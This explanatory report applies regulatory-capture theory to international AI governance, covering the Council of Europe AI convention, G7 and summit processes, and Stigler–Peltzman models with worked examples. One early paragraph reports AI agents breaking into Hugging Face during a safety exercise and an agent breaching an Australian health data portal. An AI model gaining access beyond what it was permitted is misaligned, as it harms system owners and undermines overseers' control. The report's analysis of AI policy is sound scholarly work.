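# Regulatory capture in international AI rule-making: the theories and how to apply them

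## Who makes international AI rules, and what capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Political scientists and economists first used the idea to explain why some national agencies, mostly American ones, seemed to serve the railways or airlines they supervised. Scholars later applied it to international rules, which now include rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 governments have written one treaty, a series of declarations and a voluntary code for AI developers. A few very large companies hold much of the knowledge needed to write such rules well.

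### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make these models by training very large neural networks on text, code and images, which can take thousands of specialised chips months to do. The models can write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. They can also work as "agents", which carry out tasks with little supervision, when connected to other software.

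AI agents have already caused trouble across borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports, citing Reuters, that in 2026 nearly 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. It also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia's regulators have limited reach over a developer in California. Limits like this are the usual argument for transnational rule-making, in which states, regulators' networks or private bodies write rules for several countries.

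Very few companies can build models of this kind. The main American ones in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds that the companies behind the models, chips and data centres are overwhelmingly in those two countries, with the large exception of the chipmaker TSMC, in Taiwan. Cost keeps the number of companies small. OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single training run for a future frontier model could need $100 billion of capital. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026. That may be low, since Tom's Hardware (2026) reported plans of about $725 billion from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to test such models,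 started in 2023 with £100 million for two years.

Two home governments, those of the countries where the developers are headquartered, therefore have direct authority over nearly every company that an international rule would need to bind. Most other states negotiate as customers. Many countries in the Global South, according to Chatham House, put access to computing and training data ahead of making their own rules, and middle powers have become somewhat less willing to support strict governance because they fear losing access too.

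### Where the rules come from

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds those that formally accept it. Soft law covers declarations, principles and codes of conduct that governments or companies promise to follow without a legal duty to do so. A standard is a technical document that sets out an agreed way of making, managing or testing something. Companies adopt standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. In a regulators' network, officials from national agencies work together directly and exchange methods, usually without a treaty between their states.

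The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU). Its members negotiated the text for two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, and adopted it in May 2024, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Governments that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

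The convention had not entered into force by September 2026. Signing it signals support, but a state becomes fully bound only when it ratifies, which often requires a vote in parliament. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. By September 2026 the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had all signed, but only the EU had ratified, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* dates the EU's ratification to 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification does not count towards the required three. Under the general law of treaties, signatories already may not act to defeat the convention's object and purpose. But the Conference of the Parties, which would interpret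 the text and monitor how governments apply it, cannot start work until the convention is in force. An assessor can therefore study how governments negotiated the convention, but not yet how it is enforced.

Five other forums work through soft law, joint testing or voluntary standards:

- The G7 Hiroshima AI Process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part. It produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, opened a scheme in which developers report publicly on how they apply the code. About twenty organisations filed the first reports that spring.
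- The AI summits bring together political leaders, officials and company executives. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, the last in February 2026. They yield declarations and company pledges, none of them legally binding. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration. The United States and Britain declined to sign the one in Paris.
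- The network of national AI safety and security institutes links the government bodies that test advanced models. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and without China. Members compare methods and run joint tests; they cannot make rules for anyone. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
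- The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 to summarise the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all member states, and the Assembly set its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a government.
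- ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI has worked since 2017 and published its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It tells an organisation how to manage its own AI systems, and compliance is voluntary.

The newest forum has only two members, the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the "next round" in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described earlier exchanges on AI during trade consultations a few days before the visit. The US government calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's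 preferred term for AI.

It is still rather unclear what the dialogue will do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing a report on.

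Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Trump said that safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" were a good thing. When reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as the Czech outlet iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. So far, this is very weak soft law, consisting of spoken commitments that each side describes in its own words.

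Chatham House judges that no multilateral institution has yet delivered substantial progress on global AI governance. Its explanations are mostly about states. The United States, home to many of the largest developers, sees no reason to restrain them through an international agreement when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential models. The UN works by consensus, which pulls texts towards what the least willing member will sign. The institute also cites a cause closer to capture, which is that companies have more money and technical knowledge than the officials who would regulate them. Any of these causes could produce a weak AI rule, and only some of them involve pressure from companies.

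### What capture means

In a hypothetical town, a board licenses taxis so that passengers get safe cars and honest fares. The established owners meet the board every month, supply its only figures on demand for taxis, and ask it to issue no new licences. The board agrees every year. Inspectors still take dangerous cars off the road, but passengers pay more and wait longer than they need to, and newcomers cannot enter the trade. Nobody has paid a bribe, and the board may believe the figures.

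The definition that opens this section comes from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which adds that the diversion must be consistent or repeated. The taxi board would be a case of what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, where the rule still does the public some good, though less than it could have. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with an entirely new rule and agency. The distinction matters in practice because people who detect capture often demand abolition, and the town would not be better off without its inspectors.

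Intent matters as well. If the board had capped licences on its own initiative to reduce traffic, the owners would have gained just as much from the higher fares, but this definition would not count it as capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a demanding definition will miss some real cases. They think false accusations are the more common error at present, so they ask for evidence on the public interest, the change in policy and the industry's part in it.

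### How the idea developed

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission set up under the act would satisfy the public's demand for railway supervision while that supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal", and that the older the commission grew, the more it would see things as the railways did.

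Two scholars in the 1950s treated the letter as a founding text. Samuel Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission had come to depend on the railways for political support and favoured them in return. Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) generalised this into a life cycle in which an agency starts with zeal and public backing, the public loses interest, and the agency comes to protect the industry. Both describe agencies that decline, whereas the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries as a rule obtain regulation for their own benefit from the start.

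Carpenter and Moss criticize much of what followed. They point out that Olney's letter is a forecast by one man with a stake in the matter, not evidence of how the commission later behaved. They also object to research that identifies a group that gained from a regulation and infers that the group must have arranged it. Nearly every rule redistributes income, so researchers can nearly always find a group that gained.

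They give an international example of where loose inference can lead. In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Simeon Djankov, then an economist at the World Bank, and his colleagues concluded that rules on starting a business brought no visible social benefit and mainly served politicians and bureaucrats. Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then ran a programme that recommended and tracked the loosening of such rules around the world.

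The systematic study of capture above the level of the state began with Woods and Mattli's *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009). They argued that special interests can hijack regulation more easily at the global level than anywhere else, because many global institutions are less transparent than domestic ones and face much less scrutiny from the media and public officials. They also record improvements in regulation, in shipping safety and human rights among other fields, so they examine the conditions under which capture happens. They were warning people who favoured self-regulation, networks of officials or leaving matters to technical experts. These approaches fit the Hiroshima code, the institutes' network and the ISO/IEC committee fairly well, but the book predates all three and so is not evidence that any of them has gone wrong.

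### The order of an assessment

An assessor who suspects capture in an international AI rule can work in this order:

1. Fix what would count as capture, including an account of what a good rule would do.
2. Work out who gains from the actual rule and who loses.
3. Check the conditions that favour capture: how well informed and organised the losers are, how open the rule-making body is, who holds the expertise and arrives first, and whether private standard-setters or home governments are doing the companies' work.
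4. Test whether companies caused the outcome.
5. Choose safeguards that fit the weakness found.

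## What has to be shown before a rule is called captured

An assessor who uses Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture has to establish three things about a rule:

1. A public-interest benchmark, meaning a stated and contestable account of what a good rule would do.
2. A shift in the rule away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift.

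Carpenter and Moss want the benchmark to be "defeasible", meaning that others could show it to be wrong with facts or persuasive argument. "AI should benefit humanity" fails this condition, because a lobbyist could use it to defend almost any rule. "Developers should let outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities before release" meets it, because a critic can argue that such tests detect little or cost too much. An assessor can also read a draft treaty and see whether it requires the tests.

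Successive drafts are the obvious evidence of a shift. If an early draft of a code required outside testing and the final text merely encourages it, the text has moved towards the developers. But the early draft may have been too strict, or a bargaining position that nobody expected to survive, so the assessor has to measure the shift from the benchmark, not the first draft. Under the definition, the shift must also be consistent or repeated, which is hard to show for a body that may write one AI rule in a decade. The assessor would then have to look for repetition across the clauses of one text or across several forums.

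Neither a motive nor a gain is enough to show that the industry shaped a rule. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police would want to question the son, but no court should convict him on the argument alone. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter in their book, adds that the public and the industry sometimes want the same thing. For instance, developers and the public might both prefer one international form for reporting AI incidents to thirty national ones.

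Hardly any case meets this standard in full. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes until Congress abolished it, comes closest. Critics said for years that the board ran a cartel for the established airlines, but Carpenter and Moss find that proof of the airlines' causal role "remains elusive". Assessors of AI rules will usually have less evidence, but they can still report which of the three things they have and have not established.

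### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Weak capture differs from strong capture in that the public still gains from the rule. The EU's AI Act may be an example of weak capture. According to experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), companies tried to widen the act's exemption for open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, and to raise the amount of training computation at which a model counts as advanced. If the companies succeeded, and the public interest called for the stricter version, the act would be weakly captured, since it would still restrain some developers. The interviews are evidence of the attempts but not of their effect on the final text.

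The nearest example of strong capture is an allegation about a rule that does not exist. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that a US approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and shut startups out. Governments might adopt such a process as an international licence at the large developers' urging. If the tests caught nothing dangerous and no new developer could enter the market, this would be strong capture, because the public would pay more for AI, be no safer, and so be better off without the licence. If the tests did stop dangerous releases, the same barrier to entry might be weak capture, or just a necessary drawback of a good rule.

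Strength in this sense is separate from how much control the industry has. Carpenter and Moss point out that a rule made wholly to serve an industry can still be weakly captured if the public gains something from it. Carpenter uses a different scale in an article for ProMarket, where strong capture means that industry effectively writes and implements the policy. A voluntary code drafted entirely by AI developers would be strongly captured on that scale but might be only weakly captured on the book's. The book's scale is more useful to assessors because it helps them decide whether to repair the rule or get rid of it.

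Corrosive capture occurs when companies make a rule less strict, or its enforcement less costly to them, than the public interest requires. Carpenter and Moss think most of the capture people have worried about in recent decades is corrosive. They cite two US banking regulators that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. An international AI agreement could do similar damage if governments used a weak global standard to override stronger national laws. When corrosive capture is strong, abolishing the rule would give the companies what they wanted, so Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole framework with one that imposes the missing constraints.

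They also think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have repeatedly endorsed it in elections than when a regulator does it alone. By that reasoning, a weak clause in a treaty that parliaments debated and ratified deserves slightly more benefit of the doubt than one in a summit pledge, which officials and executives can settle among themselves.

### Choosing a benchmark for AI

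Everything so far depends on a benchmark for the public interest, and there is no agreed one for AI. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 and asked which goals of regulation would be in the public interest. The experts named 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and beneficial use of AI in seven. No other goal came up in more than four, and privacy and security came up once each.

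Some of these differences are less serious than they look, because an expert who mentions only harm prevention may have nothing against privacy. But some of the goals do conflict. An exemption for small developers helps innovation, though it works against harm prevention if small developers can build dangerous models. The same exemption is therefore good policy when the benchmark is innovation and may be evidence of capture when the benchmark is harm prevention. Worldwide disagreement is probably wider than the interviews suggest, because all the experts worked in the United States, the EU or Britain. The sample included no one from the governments in the Global South that put access to computing ahead of rules.

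An assessor can take the benchmark from the rule-making body's own stated objectives. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes a domestic version, which defines capture as a departure from the intent of statutes that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld. This benchmark is attractive because someone other than the assessor chose the goal, publicly and in advance, and because courts already compare agencies' decisions with it. Internationally, no common legislature has passed an AI statute, and no court reviews the work of the G7 or the AI summits against one. There are only separate mandates, which range from the Council of Europe's on human rights to ISO and IEC's on management.

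Stated objectives can be captured too. Lodge (2014) notes in *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* that Carpenter distinguishes capture of the statute from capture of the agency that applies it. In a domestic system, a legislature writes the statute and an agency writes the rules, so an assessor can at least compare the two. In a treaty negotiation, the same delegations usually write both the objectives and the duties. If companies have persuaded them to leave a risk out of the objectives, the duties can omit it too and still match the objectives, so an assessor who compares them will find nothing wrong.

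A procedural standard avoids the argument about goals. The assessor asks whether the people affected could see drafts and comment on them, and whether officials gave reasons for their choices. These facts are fairly easy to observe, and the same questions suit both a treaty body and a standards committee. The American model is the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give notice of proposed rules and take comments, but no comparable law governs AI summits. In *Corralling Capture*, the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom argues that the Act protects rule-making better than it protects less visible decisions, such as whether to take enforcement action against a company.

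Procedure is also only indirect evidence of capture, because the definition concerns the content of the rule. Both open and closed processes can produce good or bad rules. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach makes a related criticism of Susan Webb Yackee's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. Yackee, who studies how US agencies write rules, inferred capture of American transport rules from industry's heavy involvement and consistent influence, without an account of the public good. Wallach objects that her data would look the same if the companies had simply had the better arguments. Procedures can themselves help companies. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, describes regulators who are trying to serve the public but are held up by procedural requirements and budget cuts.

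The remaining option is a welfare estimate, which adds up a rule's benefits and costs to everyone affected and compares the total with that of alternative rules. Only this method can directly distinguish weak capture from strong capture. For frontier AI, the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a testing rule costs developers $2 billion a year and makes an accident causing $1 trillion of damage slightly less likely. If it lowers the yearly probability of the accident by half a percentage point, its expected benefit is $5 billion a year, well above its cost. If it lowers the probability by a tenth of a point, the benefit is $1 billion and the rule does net harm. Experts' estimates of the reduction could easily differ by more than the 0.4 points separating these two cases.

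At the international level, the estimate also requires deciding whose welfare counts and how much. The costs of a testing rule would fall mostly on American and Chinese companies and their customers, while people everywhere would be somewhat safer. No international body has the authority to decide for all states how to weigh a dollar lost in California against a dollar saved in Kenya. Carpenter cautions more generally that an inefficient rule is not necessarily a captured one.

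None of the three benchmarks is good enough by itself. For an international AI rule, the best starting point is probably the body's own objectives, narrowed to preventing serious harm, the only goal that nearly all of Wei and colleagues' experts named. The assessor can then check whether the conclusion holds under a rough welfare estimate with both optimistic and pessimistic numbers. Procedure is better evidence of a risk of capture than of capture itself. The assessor should also write the benchmark down before finding out who gained from the rule, because the winners will always look guilty by some benchmark.

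### Too weak or too strict

People use "capture" for two nearly opposite complaints. One is that companies have kept the rules too weak. The other is that large companies have obtained strict rules that keep their rivals out, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. People made both complaints about the same companies in autumn 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies and the US government to slow the development of the most advanced models.

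Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that the companies preferred their own oversight plans to government regulation, and that talk of existential risk distracted from existing harms such as surveillance and military use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objected to those calls. It argued that the proposed regulation would strangle new companies with burdens that only rich, established developers could meet, and that developers of open models might suffer most.

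The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared rules that are too weak, or no rules at all. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that AI developers had not yet had enough commercial success to want such protection. That reason has become much weaker, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public by September 2026. Most experts did not think that American AI policy was captured in early 2024, though many worried about the amount of industry influence.

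An assessor cannot tell which complaint is right just by knowing whether a company lobbied for or against a rule. In Wallach's example, the tobacco industry fought the US Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate it in the 1990s, but in the 2000s Philip Morris lobbied hard for regulation by the same agency, perhaps to hinder new competitors. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study offered several explanations for why AI companies ask for regulation. Some companies may sincerely want to protect public safety. Others may want the law to require what they already do, so that compliance costs them nothing and their competitors have to catch up.

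The two complaints also need different evidence. An assessor who claims a rule is too weak has to identify the missing or diluted duty and the harm it would have prevented. One who claims it is too strict has to identify the developers it keeps out and explain why a lighter rule would have been just as safe. To show exclusion, the benchmark has to include competition, or the price and availability of AI, because a rule that bans every new entrant might score very well on harm prevention alone. A rule can also have both faults. For example, an audit that every developer must pay for, and that never finds anything, is both a barrier to entry and a weak safety rule.

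Companies can use their advantages to prevent legislation as well as to capture it, so the risk of capture does not favour having no rule over having one. Some writers use that risk as an argument about whether to regulate at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, warns that legislators who rush AI laws may expose the public to capture, because AI combines fast innovation with concentrated resources and companies know much more than regulators do. That is a reasonable warning about any particular bill.

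### Objections to the concept

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks capture is too elusive to prove confidently. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that people disagree about what the word means and that nobody has settled how much bias is enough, such as whether one weakened rule or one skipped inspection would count. Bad policy can also come from laziness or incompetence. Even with a shared definition, he says, each part of the claim is hard to show. Lobbying is visible, but showing its influence requires knowing what officials would have done without it. If companies persuade a regulator to cut the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, it is unclear whether they have benefited, because they are still worse off than with no rule. Their influence may simply have kept the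 regulator from imposing costs far out of proportion to the benefits.

Stating a benchmark solves part of this problem, because the rule is then compared with a good rule instead of with no rule. The companies in Coglianese's example therefore gained if the good rule was the expensive one, and did the public no harm if the good rule was the cheap one. The problem of influence remains, and so does the question of how much bias counts as capture. The phrase "consistent or repeated" excludes a single lapse but does not specify how many are needed. Coglianese does not dismiss the concept as useless. He accepts that disagreement about the right policy does not mean that "anything goes", and he asks for more careful analysis.

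Engstrom worries that the concept of capture can become empty. Virtually any policy can be framed as serving the public, so a company can always say that it was arguing for the public interest. He thinks the problem is worst where capture is supposed to work by changing how regulators think, because that looks much like ordinary persuasion. The reply is to require a benchmark that can be shown to be wrong. A developer may be right that an exemption for its models promotes innovation, but if the benchmark is harm prevention and the exempted models are as dangerous as the others, the exemption still fails. Engstrom also finds little solid evidence that concentrated interests systematically defeat the public, though he allows that scholars may have looked in the wrong place, at published rules instead of small decisions about individual companies. He values the distinction between strong and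 weak capture because the remedies differ, and he is very sceptical of reforms that rest on claims of strong capture.

There is better evidence that people use the accusation selectively than there is for most claims of capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. She gave the interest groups involved the same definition of capture and asked whether the process had been captured. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say yes. Something similar seems to happen in AI. Meta was a leading developer of open models when Yann LeCun, then one of its leading scientists, accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to get such models regulated out of existence, as The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory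 capture* reports.

This makes an accusation poor evidence, though it may still be true. If an industry had captured a rule, the groups that lost would be the first to complain, and LeCun's interest has no bearing on whether the studies were any good. An assessor can treat the complaint as a lead and apply the same three requirements whoever made it. Wallach is harsher. He thinks the word "capture" lets people question their opponents' motives without explaining why a policy is bad, and he sympathises with Judge Richard Posner's suggestion, in Carpenter and Moss's book, that scholars should perhaps retire it. An assessor who names the benchmark and says whether the rule is too weak or too strict could drop the word and lose only the claim that companies intended that result and brought it about.

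## Who gains and who loses: the Stigler–Peltzman theory across borders

Once the benchmark is written down, an assessor can ask who gains from the actual rule, who loses, and how much each side has at stake. Three economists at the University of Chicago, George Stigler, Sam Peltzman and Gary Becker, built the standard theory for answering these questions between 1971 and 1983. They treated regulation roughly as a good that politicians supply and interest groups demand. Most of their cases were American groups, such as truckers, refiners and barbers, so the theory needs some adjustment to fit AI rules that several countries write together.

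### What an industry can get from a state

No company can tax people or lawfully forbid a rival to open. States can do both, and Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, started from this power to coerce. He thought an industry might want four things from it:

- a direct subsidy;
- control over the entry of new competitors;
- measures against substitutes for its product and in favour of complements, meaning things people use with it (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread);
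- fixed prices.

Stigler argued that industries usually prefer barriers to entry over cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share a cash payment with every new refiner. Stigler proposed as a general rule that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He wrote that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since Congress created the board in 1938.

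An international body can benefit some AI developers by requiring a licence that newcomers struggle to get, imposing a duty that cheaper substitutes cannot meet, or setting a weak common standard that replaces stricter national laws. It can also make no rules, which is valuable to a company that otherwise expects strict ones. It cannot pay developers subsidies, and nobody has seriously proposed that it fix prices.

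Protection from lawsuits is a benefit that Stigler did not list. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that AI developers who opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies should get protection from liability when customers misuse their models. That protection could be worth a lot of money. Ball offers it in exchange for a higher standard of care, so whether the public gains depends on how much higher the standard really is.

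### What officials get in return

Stigler argued that a political party needs votes and resources, and that an industry seeking regulation must be prepared to provide both. Resources include campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so a company can reward a congressman by hiring his firm. A party cannot keep most of the gains for itself, since a rival party could then offer the industry better terms. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, describes politicians as self-interested, "like the rest of us", and applies the same exchange to regulators.

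The exchange is harder to picture above the level of the state, because delegates to a treaty negotiation or a standards committee do not stand for election, and companies' other means of influence are harder to count than votes. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common rules for the world's banks, consists entirely of unelected central bankers and supervisors. Companies can still offer such officials technical information or a later job, or lobby the home governments that instruct them. A government that hosts an AI summit wants the large developers to come and to sign something, so attending is a favour to the host.

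### Why small groups with large stakes win

Suppose an international rule earns five AI companies $10 billion a year by raising prices for two billion users. On average, each company gains $2 billion a year and each user loses $5.

An hour spent finding out about the rule would probably be worth more to a user than the money the rule costs them. Even a well-informed user has little reason to act. A campaign that would change the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $20 million a year to each company and five cents a year to each user.

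Organising makes the gap wider. A free rider is someone who enjoys a benefit that others paid for. If a campaign costs $100 million, any one of the five companies could pay for all of it and still come out $1.9 billion ahead, so free riding by the other four would not stop the campaign. The two billion users could match that spending for five cents each if everyone paid. If only 1% paid, each would have to give $5, which is all they stood to lose.

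Stigler argues that elections do not correct this because a vote covers every issue at once. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the voters who benefit hardly notice. By the same logic, a larger industry has more votes, but the favours it seeks cost other people more, and it has more free riders.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that every American state had set for trucks, which competed with the railways, by the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the railways mostly carried goods over long distances (and so competed less with trucks), and where the roads were better. All three effects were statistically significant. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the railway, but only 7,000 if they served two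 or more. This is decent evidence that organised interests shaped the limits, and that damage to the roads, which concerned everybody, also mattered. His other test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers, was much weaker, and he acknowledged that more than half of the estimated effects were not significant.

Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, gave more attention to pressure from the losers. He argued that the outcome depends on each group's size, how efficiently it produces pressure, and the deadweight cost, the part of the losers' loss that nobody gains. A higher deadweight cost discourages pressure from the groups that gain and encourages it from those that lose. In his theory, the same competition for influence can lead a government to favour the powerful or to correct a market failure.

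If the five companies' rule made many people stop using AI, users might lose $30 billion in total instead of $10 billion. That is still only $15 each, hardly enough to make them organize. Becker's effect probably matters more when some of the losers are large. A bank that expects to lose $50 million a year to AI-assisted fraud has a reason to hire a lobbyist, and ordinary customers may benefit too.

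### Why the winners rarely take everything

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) expressed Stigler's argument mathematically and changed one of its conclusions. In Stigler's version, one group wins, much as in an auction. Peltzman showed that a regulator who wants to maximize political support will normally give something to both sides.

Peltzman wrote the regulator's political support as M(p, π), where p is the price consumers pay and π is the industry's profit. Support falls with price and rises with profit. The regulator cannot set the two independently, because profit depends on price and production costs c, according to π = f(p, c). As the price increases from the competitive level, profit rises to a peak at the monopoly price and then declines.

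The regulator wins the most support by raising the price until the support gained from one more dollar of profit equals the support lost from the price increase needed to earn it. That price is below the monopoly price, where profit peaks, because a small cut from there costs the industry almost nothing and pleases consumers. It is also above the competitive price, unless extra profit there brings the regulator no support.

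For example, suppose consumers buy 100 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 20 to make. The monopoly price is 60, which gives a profit of 1,600 and a consumer surplus (the value consumers get beyond what they pay) of 800. Lowering the price to 55 reduces profit by only 25 and raises consumer surplus by 212.5. A regulator would oppose this price cut only if it gave the industry's profit more than 8.5 times as much weight as consumer surplus.

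Capture is therefore usually partial in this theory. Peltzman adds that a regulator will exploit differences inside each group, so some consumers may get a subsidised price and some producers may lose. Stigler had noticed something similar in the oil quotas, which gave the smallest refiners import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers in an otherwise demanding rule would fit the same pattern, whether or not it is good policy.

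### A simplified model of lax rules

Price is not the main issue in AI safety rules, so the following illustration uses rule laxity, r, instead. At r = 0 the rule is as strict as possible, and at r = 1 there is no effective rule. The functions and numbers are invented to show the logic and do not come from Peltzman or from data.

Let the companies' rents from a lax rule be 2r − r². The first steps away from strictness are worth a lot to them and the last steps very little. Let the harm to the public be r², which starts small and grows faster and faster. Officials weight the rents by a and the harm by b, and they choose r to maximise their support:

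support = a(2r − r²) − br²

Support stops rising where 2a(1 − r) = 2br. Solving this for r gives

r* = a/(a + b)

With a fixed at 1, the results for different weights on harm are as follows.

| Weight on harm (b) | Laxity chosen (r*) | Companies' rents | Harm to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

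In the model, officials choose no rule only if they give harm no weight. Even at b = 0.25, where they care four times as much about rents as about harm, the rule they choose removes 36% of the harm and costs the companies 4% of their rents. If real rule-making resembles this, the cheapest safety measures should get through even when companies are very influential. An assessor who finds them missing should therefore look for an explanation, which may be that the measures were more expensive than they seemed.

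The ideal rule is r = 0.5 if welfare counts a dollar of rent and a dollar of harm equally. If only harm prevention counts, any rule above 0 is too lax. Every rule in the table with r below 1 leaves the public with less harm than no rule would, so this model can produce weak capture but never strong capture. Strong capture is easier to imagine through barriers to entry, which the model leaves out.

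### Moving the contest above the state

Several things change when governments write a rule together, and they do not all help the companies.

When a single forum settles a question, one campaign there can replace many national ones. Suppose that lobbying one government properly costs $3 million a year and that 40 governments matter, so lobbying all of them costs $120 million. If a campaign at the forum costs $10 million, the industry saves $110 million. A campaign group with $10 million also gains, because it could previously lobby only three governments and can now be heard where the decision is made. Consolidation therefore helps anyone who can pay the lower price. Public-interest groups often still can't, because their money is scattered among national organizations that each hope another will pay.

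Voters are also further from the people who write international rules. A French or Kenyan voter who dislikes a clause in a treaty cannot vote against the delegates who drafted it, and can at most punish one of the dozens of governments involved. This lowers b in the model.

Banking is an example of how few companies take part in international rule-making. *When Banks Lobby* (2017) compared a dataset of more than 33,000 banks with the letters sent to the Basel Committee between 2010 and 2014, while it was negotiating Basel III, its main response to the financial crisis. Only 143 banking companies wrote, fewer than one bank in 200, and they were mostly wealthy and international.

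The study also found that banks with stricter rules at home were more likely to lobby, apparently because they wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. Banks whose home rules were much laxer than the new standard would have had to change most, but they were not clearly more active. These findings count against the assumption that international lobbying always aims at weaker rules. However, the motive is an inference from which banks wrote letters. The analysis also leaves out the transnational financial associations, which submitted nearly 40% of the contributions and may have wanted something else.

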